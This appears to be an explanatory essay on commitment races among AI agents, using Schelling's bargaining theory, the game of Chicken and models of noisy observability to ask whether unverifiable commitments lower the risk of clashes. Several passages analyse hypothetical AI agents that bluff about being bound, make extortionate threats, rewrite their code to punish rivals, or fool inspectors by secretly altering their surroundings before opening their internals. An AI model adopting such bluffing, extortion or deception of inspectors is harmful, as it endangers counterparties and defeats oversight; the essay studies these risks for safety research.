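# Whether unverifiable commitments make commitment races among AI agents less dangerous

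## What a commitment race is and when a commitment works

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a step by which an agent removes or penalises its own later options so that it will act in a stated way even if doing so later harms it. An army that burns the bridges behind it has made a commitment, and so has a buyer who signs a contract to forfeit money if they pay more than a stated price. Such steps change what the other side should do, because it is often better off giving way to an opponent that cannot retreat. When every agent can see this, each has a reason to commit before the others do. The result is a commitment race, in which all of them commit earlier and with less thought than would be best for the group. The worst outcome is a clash, in which both sides hold out and both lose.

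The idea grew out of the study of wage disputes and nuclear crises. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI agents are starting to act for people in markets and negotiations. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving these agents commitment devices, which are mechanisms for enforcing commitments, such as escrow payments and legal contracts. It argues that rational parties sometimes miss a cooperative outcome because they cannot credibly commit to doing their part. But a device that enforces promises might also enforce threats, and the danger depends a good deal on whether a rival can tell a real commitment from a fake one.

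### Chicken, and a game for dividing ten

The usual model of a clash is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other. The one who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves both may die. Lawrence Freedman, a professor of war studies, traced the game's history in the New Statesman in 2017. In the film *Rebel Without a Cause* (1955), teenagers race stolen cars towards a cliff edge, and the first to jump out is the "chicken". Bertrand Russell, then campaigning against nuclear weapons, changed this to two cars on a collision course and likened the superpowers to the drivers. Freedman adds that the logic of the game rewards going further than boasting, so a driver might feign drunkenness or throw the steering wheel out of the window. Throwing out the wheel makes it impossible to swerve, while a driver who feigns drunkenness still can and has to hope that the other one does not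 guess.

The economist Thomas Schelling had already explained why throwing away the wheel might be sensible. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows how much the buyer values the house, the seller has little reason to believe a bare refusal to pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

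We can compute the stakes in a small game where two agents, A and B, divide 10. Each agent either concedes or holds out. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B concedes | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **A concedes** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A holds out** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Before the agents choose, either one may bind itself to holding out, or may claim to have done so. A bound agent cannot back down, whether or not anyone knows it is bound, while an agent that has only claimed to be bound can still hold out or back down.

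Without commitments, the game has no obvious solution. An agent should concede if it expects its rival to hold out, since it then gets 2 instead of 0, and hold out if it expects its rival to concede, since it then gets 8 instead of 5. This leaves three stable outcomes. In two of them, one agent holds out and the other concedes. In the third, each agent holds out with a probability of 60 per cent. Conceding then brings an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2, and holding out brings 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so neither agent has a reason to change. Both hold out 36 per cent of the time.

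Once A has given up the option of conceding, and B knows it, B can choose only between 2 and 0, so B takes 2 and A gets 8. An agent's first-mover advantage is the extra payoff it earns by acting first, in full view of its rival. Here that advantage is 3 compared with an even split, or 4.8 compared with the uncertain stand-off. Schelling described a two-by-two game with the same structure, in which whoever commits first wins, but if both commit by mistake they lock themselves into stalemate.

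### Why agents commit too early

People began using the term "commitment race" about AI much later. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that "consequentialist" agents want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that disaster can follow when they make them too soon. The post uses the word more narrowly than moral philosophers do, to mean agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. Such an agent treats a bad choice the same way whether or not a threat created it.

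*The Commitment Races problem* calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten whenever they think the victim might give in and will not retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation usually limits this behavior. For example, even an agent of this type will not give its lunch money to a schoolyard bully if doing so invites years of bullying. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, this concern no longer restrains them, and whoever commits first can steer everyone who commits later.

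Which agent commits "first" depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, which can differ from the order in which they act. An agent will adapt to a rival's commitment if it learns of it before binding itself, but not if it learns of it afterward. More knowledge normally leads to a better decision, but here some of it weakens the agent's position, so each agent has a motive to stop learning and commit while it still knows little. According to Kokotajlo, this motive pushes agents to act much sooner than would otherwise be best, though they will weigh it against the value of thinking longer and may not always follow it.

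The game for dividing ten shows how strong the incentive to commit can be. Suppose that two unbound agents would split evenly, that an unbound agent always concedes to a bound one, and that each must decide whether to bind itself before it hears from the other. Let *r* be A's estimate of the probability that B is binding itself. A's expected payoff is 8(1 − *r*) if it binds itself and 2*r* + 5(1 − *r*) if it waits, so binding is better whenever *r* is below 0.6. Even if A thinks B is as likely as not to bind itself, A should still do so, for an expected 4 rather than 3.5. If both agents reason this way from the same estimate, both get 0, when they could have had 5 each if both had waited.

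Schelling had described the same problem among people. He imagined a society where the words "cross my heart" make a promise absolutely binding, so bargaining consists of making a firm offer first. If the parties bargain by letter and each offer binds once signed, one party may sign while the other's letter is still in the post. Both are then committed to incompatible prices, and no sale takes place. Schelling expected the parties to foresee this risk and take it into account. Kokotajlo worries that this may not be enough, because whoever hesitates longest gets the worst of the bargain.

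His example concerns two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities as broad as a human's. After thinking briefly about game theory, each rewrites itself to resist bullies and punish them severely. They define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained from any acceptable deal. Years later the two meet, discover the difference and find themselves locked into all-out war.

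The gap between the two standards is easy to produce. Let two AIs divide 10 units of computing power, of which the second can use no more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the first AI could at best have had 10 and the second 5, so each receives two thirds of its maximum: 6⅔ for the first and 3⅓ for the second. If the first AI lives by Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second by Nash, each asks for what it sincerely takes to be its due and each looks like a bully to the other. (In the game for dividing ten the two sides are alike, both rules prescribe 5 each, and this quarrel cannot arise.)

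The war also requires commitments that agents cannot back out of. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) builds a formal model on Schelling's theory in which agents can back down if they accept a penalty. Incompatible demands in this model lead to delay and then to concessions that incur the penalty, which is bad but much better than permanent war. Kokotajlo did not present the war as the likely outcome. He described his claims as "weakly held" and said that the stakes justified more thought than the problem had received, though a note added to the post in September 2020 ranks the problem among the most important things to be thinking about.

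### Binding, notice and belief

For a commitment to work, the agent must have really bound itself (binding), its rival must learn of the commitment in time to act on it (notice), and the rival must believe it (belief). Any one of these can be missing while the other two are present.

Some commitments bind more firmly than others. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" devices, which change an agent's incentives, for instance through a penalty, from "hard" ones, which remove options altogether. Soft devices can be undone. In the house example, Schelling points out that the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Sincerity does not make a commitment binding either. In his 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling writes that nations have bluffed, but they have also made threats in earnest and then changed their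 minds when the moment came.

A feigned commitment is a false claim to have bound oneself. If the rival hears the claim and believes it, the rival concedes, and the pretender gets the same 8 as an agent that had actually bound itself. Only notice and belief affect the rival's choice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that the agent will follow through, so a successful bluff is credible by that definition. Binding matters only if the rival refuses to concede, because the pretender can then still retreat and take 2, while the bound agent goes into the clash.

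Notice is the part that theorists most often take for granted. In the standard model of commitment, the Stackelberg game, a leader commits and a follower then chooses. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) observes that, with rare exceptions in the literature, the follower always sees the commitment. A commitment that the follower doesn't see is worthless. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but the attack comes a few days before the planned announcement. In the game for dividing ten, suppose B doesn't know about A's commitment and still holds out six times in ten. A gets 8 the other four times, for an average of 3.2, which is what it could have expected without committing. A has also lost the chance to concede if it finds out that B cannot. Schelling calls a commitment that the other side cannot see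 "a needless surrender of flexibility".

A rival may know about a real commitment and still not believe it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling remarks that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. Saying that one will fight does not make it true, and may not convince anyone even when it is true. Disbelief is worst for an agent that told the truth. If B takes A's real commitment for a bluff and holds out, A cannot back down, and both get 0.

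How accurately a rival judges a commitment depends on what it can check. Schelling's bet is a verifiable commitment because the buyer can show the seller a recorded and certified contract. An unverifiable commitment is one that a counterpart cannot tell from a feigned one. A partly verifiable commitment is one that a counterpart can check, but only with error. The checker may mistake a feigned commitment for a real one (a false alarm) and settle for 2 when it could have made its rival yield by holding out. It may also mistake a real commitment for a feigned one (a miss) and hold out against an agent that cannot yield.

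Commitments on the road are often only partly verifiable. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a benchmark for AI drivers, includes a version of Chicken at a T-junction in which the other car will either drive through regardless or brake, and the AI has to work out which from what it can observe. In another scenario, a pedestrian either steps into the road or only feints, and the AI must brake for real crossers without overreacting to feints. The later a pedestrian commits, the less time the car has to react, so the car may both doubt the commitment and learn of it too late.

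### Whether AI agents would find commitment easier

People find it hard to make commitments of this kind. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, only a collection of mostly ambiguous or unsure methods. *The Commitment Races problem* answers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society by arguing that an AGI could make a devastating commitment far more easily than a person, because it need only alter its code. It adds that credibility will be "much easier" too, that some AGIs may be hard to retaliate against, and that reputation may restrain them less than it restrains humans. Finally, it notes that brutal threats and costly fights do happen among humans, especially under anarchy, and argues that an AGI ought to do better than that.

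An agent can bind itself by altering its code, but this alone doesn't ensure that other agents know about the commitment or believe it. For that, Kokotajlo's post relies mainly on what it calls the acausal context, where agents exchange no messages and each decides by reasoning about how the other thinks. Kokotajlo writes that bluffing is impossible if others can in effect observe an agent's thoughts. This claim has much less support for agents that interact in the ordinary way. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitment schemes, in which an agent's promise depends on what others commit to, require agents to reveal their strategies or even their source code, and that this may be impractical.

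People still have a strong incentive to make AI commitments believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* expects people to build systems that can commit credibly because, for example, others can trust an AI with private information if it is bound to erase it. It warns that the same ability enables extortion and brinkmanship. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) predicts that agents in deployed systems will explicitly optimise for being the "Stackelberg player", the one that commits first and leaves the others to adapt.

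The question is whether commitment races among AI agents are less dangerous when the agents cannot verify each other's commitments. The answer matters in practice because developers can choose how much proof of commitment to let their systems offer.

On one view, unverifiable commitments make commitment races less dangerous. If any agent can falsely claim, without penalty, to have bound itself, rational counterparts will ignore every claim they cannot check. An agent then gains nothing by committing first, so it has no reason to hurry.

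The opposing answer is that real agents will be able to partly check each other's claims, and will trust those checks too much. Some will then mistake a real commitment for a bluff and challenge it, causing the clash that both sides wanted to avoid.

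## Why free counterfeiting removes the reward for committing first

The optimistic view depends on the difference between making a commitment and convincing a rival that one has made it. A commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* objected that the post leaves out communication. The commenter argued that a commitment is useless unless an agent can credibly communicate it to its opponent, so an agent has no reason to rewrite itself unless it expects others to observe the change. A respondent argued that this problem disappears in the acausal context, where each agent works out how the other thinks. The respondent granted that matters are messier between agents that interact in the ordinary way, but maintained that races might still happen there.

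Agents that interact in the ordinary way have to rely on messages and whatever inspection they can manage, and they may not learn much from inspection. Another reader remarked that reading an AI's code might not be enough, because the AI could throw away its steering wheel while an outside helper stands ready to fit a new one at the last minute. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of the ways advanced AI systems could bind themselves, describes a similar trick in which an agent secretly changes something in its surroundings and only then opens its internal structure to inspection. According to the survey, ruling this out would take the inspector substantial resources. In both cases the inspector may read the code correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

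If agents can fake commitments this easily, the optimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Claiming to be bound costs nothing, and a rival cannot tell a false claim from a true one, so every agent makes the claim.
2. Because bound and unbound agents all make the same claim, hearing it tells a rival nothing.
3. The rival therefore acts on its prior belief, which is the estimate it already held of how likely such an agent is to be bound.
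4. An agent that really binds itself wins no more concessions than one that pretends, and it cannot escape a clash if the rival refuses to concede.
5. No agent gains by binding itself, so none has a reason to hurry.

The argument requires only that agents can lie freely about their commitments and know that their rivals can too, so it doesn't depend on goodwill.

### Why a free claim tells a rival nothing

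Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot verify it. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) presents a framework for both cheap talk and disclosure, in which rules determine whether information is verifiable.

Cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides want the same thing. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and both want to get past safely, one can believe the other's shout of "I'll keep left", because neither gains by lying. But in Chicken, an agent wants its rival to think it is committed whether or not it is, so honest agents and liars send the same message.

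Suppose 30 of every 100 agents are really bound, and all 30 say so. If the other 70 say so too, a rival that hears the claim should still give it a 30 per cent chance of being true. If only 7 of the 70 lie, 30 of the 37 claimants are bound, and the rival should raise that chance to 81 per cent. Because lying is free, it is common, and the claim no longer persuades rivals.

Real commitments can lose their meaning in the same way. *Brook No Compromise* formally models bargaining between players who differ in how much they lose by compromising. Once one player races to commit whatever its type, its opponent can no longer infer from the commitment how willing that player is to compromise. An opponent of the "soft" type then waits even longer before playing hardball. This supports the inference that a commitment everyone makes carries no information. But one player in the model still races, so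 the loss of information does not end a race by itself. The race ends only if binding oneself stops being advantageous, which depends on how rivals respond to claims they have learned to disregard.

### When conceding is the better reply

In the game for dividing ten, suppose A claims to be bound and B has to decide whether to concede. Let *p* be B's estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Suppose also that if A is bluffing, it maintains the claim until B refuses, then gives way.

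If B concedes, it gets 2 whether A is bound or bluffing. If B holds out, it gets 8 from a bluffer and 0 from a bound agent, for an average of 8(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that A is bound. The two replies are equally good when 8(1 − *p*) = 2, so B's concession threshold is *p* = 0.75. B should concede only if it thinks A is more than 75% likely to be bound.

The threshold is this high because B can win 8 by calling a bluff and gives up only 2 by trying. It falls quickly as clashes get worse. If a clash leaves each side with −92 instead of 0, holding out gives B an average of 8(1 − *p*) − 92*p*, and B should concede once *p* passes 6 per cent. The threshold also falls if some bluffers are stubborn. If a clash is again worth 0 but half of the bluffers hold out, B wins only half of its encounters with bluffers, and the threshold drops to 50 per cent.

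So rivals are least likely to ignore a claim of commitment when the stakes are highest. If an agent could start an all-out war, B may give way on even a slight suspicion that the agent is committed, although the claim itself is no evidence that it is.

### What the prior share of bound agents does

Agents can concede often even when claims to be bound are worthless, because an agent that ignores a claim keeps its prior belief, which may be enough to justify conceding. If B knows that 80 of every 100 agents are bound, holding out has an expected payoff of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, which is less than the 2 it gets for conceding. B should therefore concede whether or not the other agent claims to be bound.

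This gives no individual agent a reason to bind itself. Since B concedes to everyone, A gets 8 whether it is bound or not. If agents can choose, they may as well stay free and let the others keep the prior high. As more of them do so, the share of bound agents falls towards the threshold, and B starts to hold out. Something else must keep the share above three quarters, such as developers who build inflexible agents. A share that high would also make clashes common. If agents meet at random and 80 per cent are bound, both sides are bound in 64 per cent of encounters, and all of those end in a clash.

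The calculation changes for a developer that controls many agents. Suppose it has 1,000 agents of the same make, 700 of them bound, and rivals know this figure but cannot tell which ones are bound. Rivals hold out against all of them, so the 700 bound agents get 0 and the 300 pretenders get 2, for an average of 0.6. If the developer binds another 60, the bound share rises to 76 per cent, rivals start to concede, and all 1,000 agents get 8.

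No single agent could have brought this about by binding itself, but the developer could, and it would want to do so before a competitor did. The race would then be between developers rather than agents. This works only if rivals can learn the overall share, for instance from an audit or a record of past stand-offs. They could then partly verify the commitments as a group, even though nobody can verify them individually.

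### Why feigning beats binding

Suppose rivals believe real and feigned commitments equally often, and let *z* be the probability that B concedes to a claim. An agent that has bound itself gets 8 if B concedes and 0 if B refuses, so it averages 8*z*. An agent that only pretends to be bound also gets 8 if B concedes, but it can still get 2 if B refuses, so it averages 8*z* + 2(1 − *z*). If B concedes half the time, the pretender expects 5 and the bound agent expects 4. The two do equally well only if B always concedes.

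The optimistic argument depends mostly on this comparison. Because the comparison holds for every value of *z*, an agent that wants the benefits of a commitment should fake one, whether its rivals are gullible or suspicious and however they arrived at their beliefs.

The comparison also makes up for a weakness in the first step, which assumes that every agent will claim to be bound because claims are free. A bluffer that gets caught can do worse than an agent that stays silent. Suppose a silent agent can expect 3.2, as in the uncertain stand-off, while a bluffer gets 8 if its rival yields and 2 if its rival resists. Bluffing is then worthwhile only if it succeeds at least one time in five, since 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2. If rivals resist more than four times in five, some unbound agents will prefer to stay silent, and claims will start to carry information again.

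If 30 of every 100 agents are bound, for example, behavior could settle at a point where only 10 of the other 70 lie. Three quarters of claimants would then be telling the truth, which puts rivals exactly at the concession threshold, and they might concede to one claim in five. A bound agent would still expect only 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, half of what it could have had by staying unbound and keeping quiet. So free counterfeiting can remove the reward for committing even when claims are informative, as long as a lie works as often as the truth.

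Agents that expect to meet again may have more to lose by lying. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of lending an expensive camera, which seems less risky with a sibling than with a stranger because siblings are likely to deal with each other often. If an agent is caught bluffing, the same rival may hold out against it next time. This would make agents more reluctant to bluff and their claims more believable. The optimistic argument therefore fits one-off meetings between strangers better than long relationships, though reputation also restrains threats more in long relationships.

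The result depends much more on the assumption that rivals believe true and false claims equally often. If a check leads rivals to concede to real commitments more often than to fake ones, binding can be worthwhile again, depending on the check's error rates. Suppose the check exposes every fake commitment. An agent that stays silent expects 3.2, so one that binds itself does better if more than 40 per cent of its rivals concede to it (0.4 × 8 = 3.2). Binding can therefore be worthwhile even if the check recognises fewer than half of real commitments.

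### Agents that bind themselves anyway

Some agents will bind themselves even when it doesn't benefit them. An agent may misjudge its rivals or commit before it learns how freely others lie. Its developer may also have built in a fixed rule, such as a ban on paying ransoms, for another purpose. Such an agent is telling the truth when it says it is bound, but every bluffing agent makes the same claim. If its rivals think the chance that it is bound is below 75 per cent, they hold out, and both sides get 0.

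This can happen often even when the rivals are neither reckless nor badly informed. Suppose B knows that 70 of every 100 claimants are bound. Holding out brings B 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 on average, more than the 2 it gets by yielding, so B holds out against all 100 and clashes with the 70 who are bound. A rational agent may therefore disregard claims that it knows are mostly true, which makes "Rational counterparts will ignore claims they cannot check" less reassuring than it sounds.

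Bound agents might become rarer over time. They get 0 in each of these encounters while pretenders get 2, so developers who copy whatever works will build fewer of them. That could help in markets where agents bargain thousands of times a day and a failed deal does little harm, but it helps much less if the first clash is a war.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than humans, discusses agents that nobody can negotiate with because they have turned themselves into "rocks with ultimatums". According to the post, such agents win in theory, but no intelligent being with real power can become a rock so convincingly that others know about it before settling on their own ultimatums. An agent therefore has to choose a demand, such as half of a pie, that will fit with demands it hasn't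 seen.

The post also proposes a way to make misjudged demands less destructive. Suppose each side binds itself to take 51 per cent of a pie and to destroy whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. When the two meet, each penalty shrinks the other side's share and so triggers a further penalty, until each side has 47 per cent and 6 per cent of the pie has been destroyed. In the game of dividing ten, two bound agents destroy all of it. The harm from mistaken commitments therefore depends a good deal on what agents have bound themselves to do, and a graduated penalty is far safer than a flat refusal. However, the scheme works well only if the demands add up to little more than the whole pie, and the post acknowledges that a large overlap would destroy much more.

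An agent might hide the fact that it became a rock on purpose, hoping that its rivals would treat it as a plain obstacle and work around it. A reader who replied to the post thought this ploy would defeat itself. If most of the rocks that agents meet were made by schemers who hid what they had done, agents would suspect every rock and refuse its demands to punish whoever may have made it.

A note added to the post on 16 April 2025 describes a "potentially fatal flaw" in its reasoning. An agent could decide to yield only to rocks that bound themselves before they knew it would make this exception. It would then avoid clashes with those rocks, apparently without encouraging anyone to become one, since the exception leaves out agents that bind themselves to exploit it. But an agent that commits early, in ignorance of the exception, would then win, and the race may return. To apply the exception,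 an agent must know when a rival bound itself and what the rival knew at the time. If agents have only messages to go on and can lie freely, pretenders can invent that history as easily as they invent the commitment, so the flaw matters more when agents can see into each other's thinking.

### What remains when nobody believes a claim

If both agents claim to be bound and each ignores the other's claim, neither can count on the other to back down when refused. They then play the same game as if neither had spoken, with its 36 per cent chance of a clash.

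Hidden commitments can leave the outcome of this game unchanged. Suppose 30 per cent of agents are secretly bound, and everyone knows the figure. The unbound agents then hold out only three times in seven, which keeps the overall rate of holding out at 60 per cent (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6) and the clash rate at 36 per cent. Bound and unbound agents both still have an expected payoff of 3.2.

Binding becomes costly once more than 60 per cent of agents are bound. Unbound agents then always concede, and every additional bound agent makes clashes more frequent. (The tipping point is lower than the concession threshold of 75 per cent because an agent that concedes in this game may meet another that concedes too, and then gets 5 instead of 2.)

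By contrast, a single commitment that B sees and believes leads to no clash. To judge the effect of unverifiability, we also need to know how often agents clash in a race. Suppose each agent must decide whether to bind itself before it hears from the other, and that both then learn the truth. If only one is bound, the other concedes. If neither is bound, they play the original game and expect 3.2 each. When each agent binds itself about 71 per cent of the time, neither can do better by changing how often it does so. Binding then brings 0.29 × 8 and waiting brings 0.71 × 2 + 0.29 × 3.2, both about 2.35. Both agents are bound, and therefore clash, in about half of all encounters. Clashes between unbound agents occur in another 3 per cent.

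| Situation | A expects | B expects | Chance of a clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commits first, and B sees and believes it | 8 | 2 | 0% |
| Both can make believable commitments, but must decide without seeing each other's | 2.35 | 2.35 | 53% |
| Neither can make a believable commitment | 3.2 | 3.2 | 36% |

In this game, free counterfeiting reduces the danger of a commitment race. It cuts the chance of a clash from 53 to 36 per cent and leaves both agents better off. But more than a third of encounters still end in a clash. Agents that have stopped racing to commit still want the larger share, and they still have to guess which of them will give way.

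The benefit is larger if unbound agents reliably split evenly. In a race, agents with this habit bind themselves 60 per cent of the time and clash in 36 per cent of encounters. If nobody could make a believable commitment, they would get 5 each and never clash. But the rules of the game don't support an even split, because an agent that expects its rival to concede does better by holding out. Something outside the game, such as a norm or the prospect of future dealings, has to keep both agents to the habit.

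The figures probably also understate the benefit because they treat all clashes as equally bad. Two bound agents cannot end their clash, while two unbound agents that have held out may still back down before they lose everything, much as agents do in Dutta's model. This doesn't apply to a crash at a road junction, which is over before either side can back down.

Together, the agents also do worse with unverifiable commitments than with commitments made in an orderly sequence. When A commits first and B believes it, they share the full 10, whereas without believable commitments they can expect only 6.4 between them. B would still prefer to have no believable commitments, because it would then expect 3.2 instead of 2. But if each agent had an even chance of committing first and didn't yet know the order, each would expect 5 from the orderly sequence.

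## How small errors in observation affect the first mover's advantage

When agents can fake commitments without effort or penalty, their rivals have no evidence to go on. Most observation is more reliable than that. An inspection, for example, is usually right and occasionally wrong. But Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, dropped the usual assumption that the second player sees the first move perfectly, and found that even a slight amount of noise can eliminate the first mover's entire advantage.

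This result is the strongest formal support for the view that unverifiable commitments make races less dangerous. If a first mover gains an advantage only when others can observe its commitment perfectly, AI agents that can check each other only imperfectly should have little reason to race.

### Why a follower might ignore a report that is 99 per cent accurate

Bagwell illustrated the result with a two-by-two game, which Turocy (2016) solves by computer in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. We can think of the game as a market with two firms. The leader either expands its output or keeps it unchanged, and the follower then either cuts its output or keeps it unchanged. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

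| | Follower cuts back | Follower stays put |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader stays put** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader earns 1 more by staying put than by expanding. If the firms choose at the same time, the follower expects the leader to stay put and does the same, so each gets 4. If the leader instead expands first, in full view of the follower, the follower cuts back, because that earns it 2 and staying put would earn it only 1. The leader then gets 5, so its first-mover advantage is 1.

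Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is right 99 times in 100. If the follower is certain that the leader has expanded, it will treat any report to the contrary as a mistake and cut back anyway. The leader then does better by staying put, which gets it 6, so the follower's belief is wrong. If the follower is certain that the leader has stayed put, it will dismiss any report of expansion. The leader then gets 3 by expanding and 4 by staying put, so it stays put and the follower's belief is correct.

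The second case is the only equilibrium in pure strategies. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and a pure strategy involves no randomness. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, state the general result that if the follower always has a single best reply, the noisy game has the same pure equilibria as the game in which both players move at the same time.

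The argument works just as well if the report is wrong only one time in a million. The follower deduces what a rational leader must have done, and is so certain of that deduction that no evidence would change its mind.

### How much doubt brings the advantage back

In this example, the follower should cut back whenever it thinks expansion is more likely than not. It should therefore follow a 99 per cent accurate report, whichever move is reported, as long as it had given expansion between a 1 and a 99 per cent chance beforehand. The leader then expects 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 3 = 4.98 from expanding and only 4.02 from staying put, so it keeps nearly all of its advantage.

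In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), van Damme and Hurkens showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the original first-mover outcome.

In the example, the leader expands 99 times in 100. Over 10,000 plays it expands 9,900 times, and 99 of those produce a false report that it stayed put. It stays put the other 100 times, and 99 of those produce a true report. A follower that hears "stayed put" therefore faces even odds that the report is true, and it expects to do equally well whether or not it cuts back. If it cuts back 49 per cent of the time after such a report, and always after a report of expansion, the leader expects 4.99 from either move and has no reason to change.

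There is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely expands:

| Equilibrium with 99% accuracy | Leader expands | Follower cuts back after a report of expansion | Follower cuts back after a report of staying put | Leader expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Never | Never | Never | 4 |
| Mixed, low commitment | 1% | 51% | Never | 4.01 |
| Mixed, high commitment | 99% | Always | 49% | 4.99 |

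If the error rate is ε, the leader in the high-commitment equilibrium expands with probability 1 − ε. After a report that the leader did not expand, the follower cuts back with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). At an error rate of 10 per cent, this probability is 37.5 per cent and the leader's expected payoff is still about 4.88. The probability reaches zero at an error rate of 25 per cent, which matches Turocy's finding that the high-commitment equilibrium needs a report at least 75 per cent accurate. Up to that point, the leader's advantage shrinks gradually as the error rate rises.

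But the rules of the game don't determine which of the three equilibria the players should expect. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how rational players settle on one equilibrium, and the combined theory selects the high-commitment one. Someone who rejects those theories can still defend Bagwell's answer. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, in games with more than two players, at least one outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives small noise, except when payoffs coincide in special ways.

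A mixed equilibrium may seem contrived, since the leader must sometimes stay put without benefiting from it. Private information can create the same doubt more naturally. Maggi's *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (1999) analyzes how the value of commitment depends on the noise and on the follower's uncertainty about something the leader knows about itself.

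A small change to Bagwell's example shows why both matter. Suppose 5 per cent of leaders always expand, another 5 per cent never do, and the follower cannot tell which kind it faces. The chance of expansion then lies between 5 and 95 per cent whatever ordinary leaders do, so the follower always acts on a 99 per cent accurate report. Ordinary leaders therefore expand without needing to randomise, and expect a payoff of 4.98. The equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage disappears. With a 10 per cent error rate, there would be too few of these unusual leaders to have this effect. If all ordinary leaders expanded, the follower would again dismiss reports that a leader had not.

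*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) argues from this kind of reasoning that the advantage will rarely vanish in practice. It vanishes only if the follower has no use for information about the leader's move, which requires being completely certain of that move without seeing it. The argument is persuasive for AI agents built by different developers, since each will have some doubt about the other's goals and competence. It is weaker for copies of the same system, which may predict each other very well.

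### Blanks, fees and bounded errors

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a similar market in which the follower either sees the leader's choice perfectly or sees nothing, so it knows when it has missed the move. Each firm gets 6 without a first mover, and the leader gets 7 if it can lead. In pure strategies, the leader keeps the full 7 as long as the follower sees its move at least three times in four. It loses the advantage only if the follower sees the move two times in three or less. Between those values, no pure equilibrium exists. Missing the move one time in four can thus harm a first mover less than an undetected error one time in a hundred, because the follower can trust whatever it does see.

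The follower may also have to pay to observe the leader's move. A follower that is sure what the leader did will not pay even a tiny fee to check, and a leader that expects no check has no reason to commit. Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, including competition on output and on price, a small fee leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the follower could not see the leader's move.

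In Bagwell's two-by-two game, the leader can still get the full 5 when a perfect look lowers the follower's payoff by 0.05. This happens in an equilibrium where the leader expands 95 per cent of the time and the follower looks half the time, cutting back whenever it doesn't look. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, likewise found a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in a contest where the follower chooses how precise a signal to get and gives up some payoff to get it. *The Fragility of Commitment* itself reports that the value returns if players are boundedly rational, for example if they usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. The possibility of a slip gives the follower a reason to check what the leader did.

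The size of the possible errors also matters. *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?*, a survey of experiments by Hildenbrand (2010), describes a market where the price is 30 minus total output and each unit costs 6 to make. Two firms that choose at the same time each produce 8 and earn 64. A leader whose move the follower can see produces 12 and earns 72, while the follower produces 6 and earns 36. If the follower were certain that the leader would produce 12 and ignored all reports of its actual output, the leader could cut its output to 9 and earn 81. This incentive to produce less is why the leader's advantage disappears in pure strategies.

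In Bagwell's game, any report can follow any move, so the follower can always attribute an unexpected report to error. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) examines a duopoly that Maggi first studied, in which the reported output always falls within a band around the true one. If the error could never exceed half a unit, a reading of 9 would prove that the leader had not produced 12. The follower would raise its output to about 7.5, and the leader would earn about 67.5 instead of 81.

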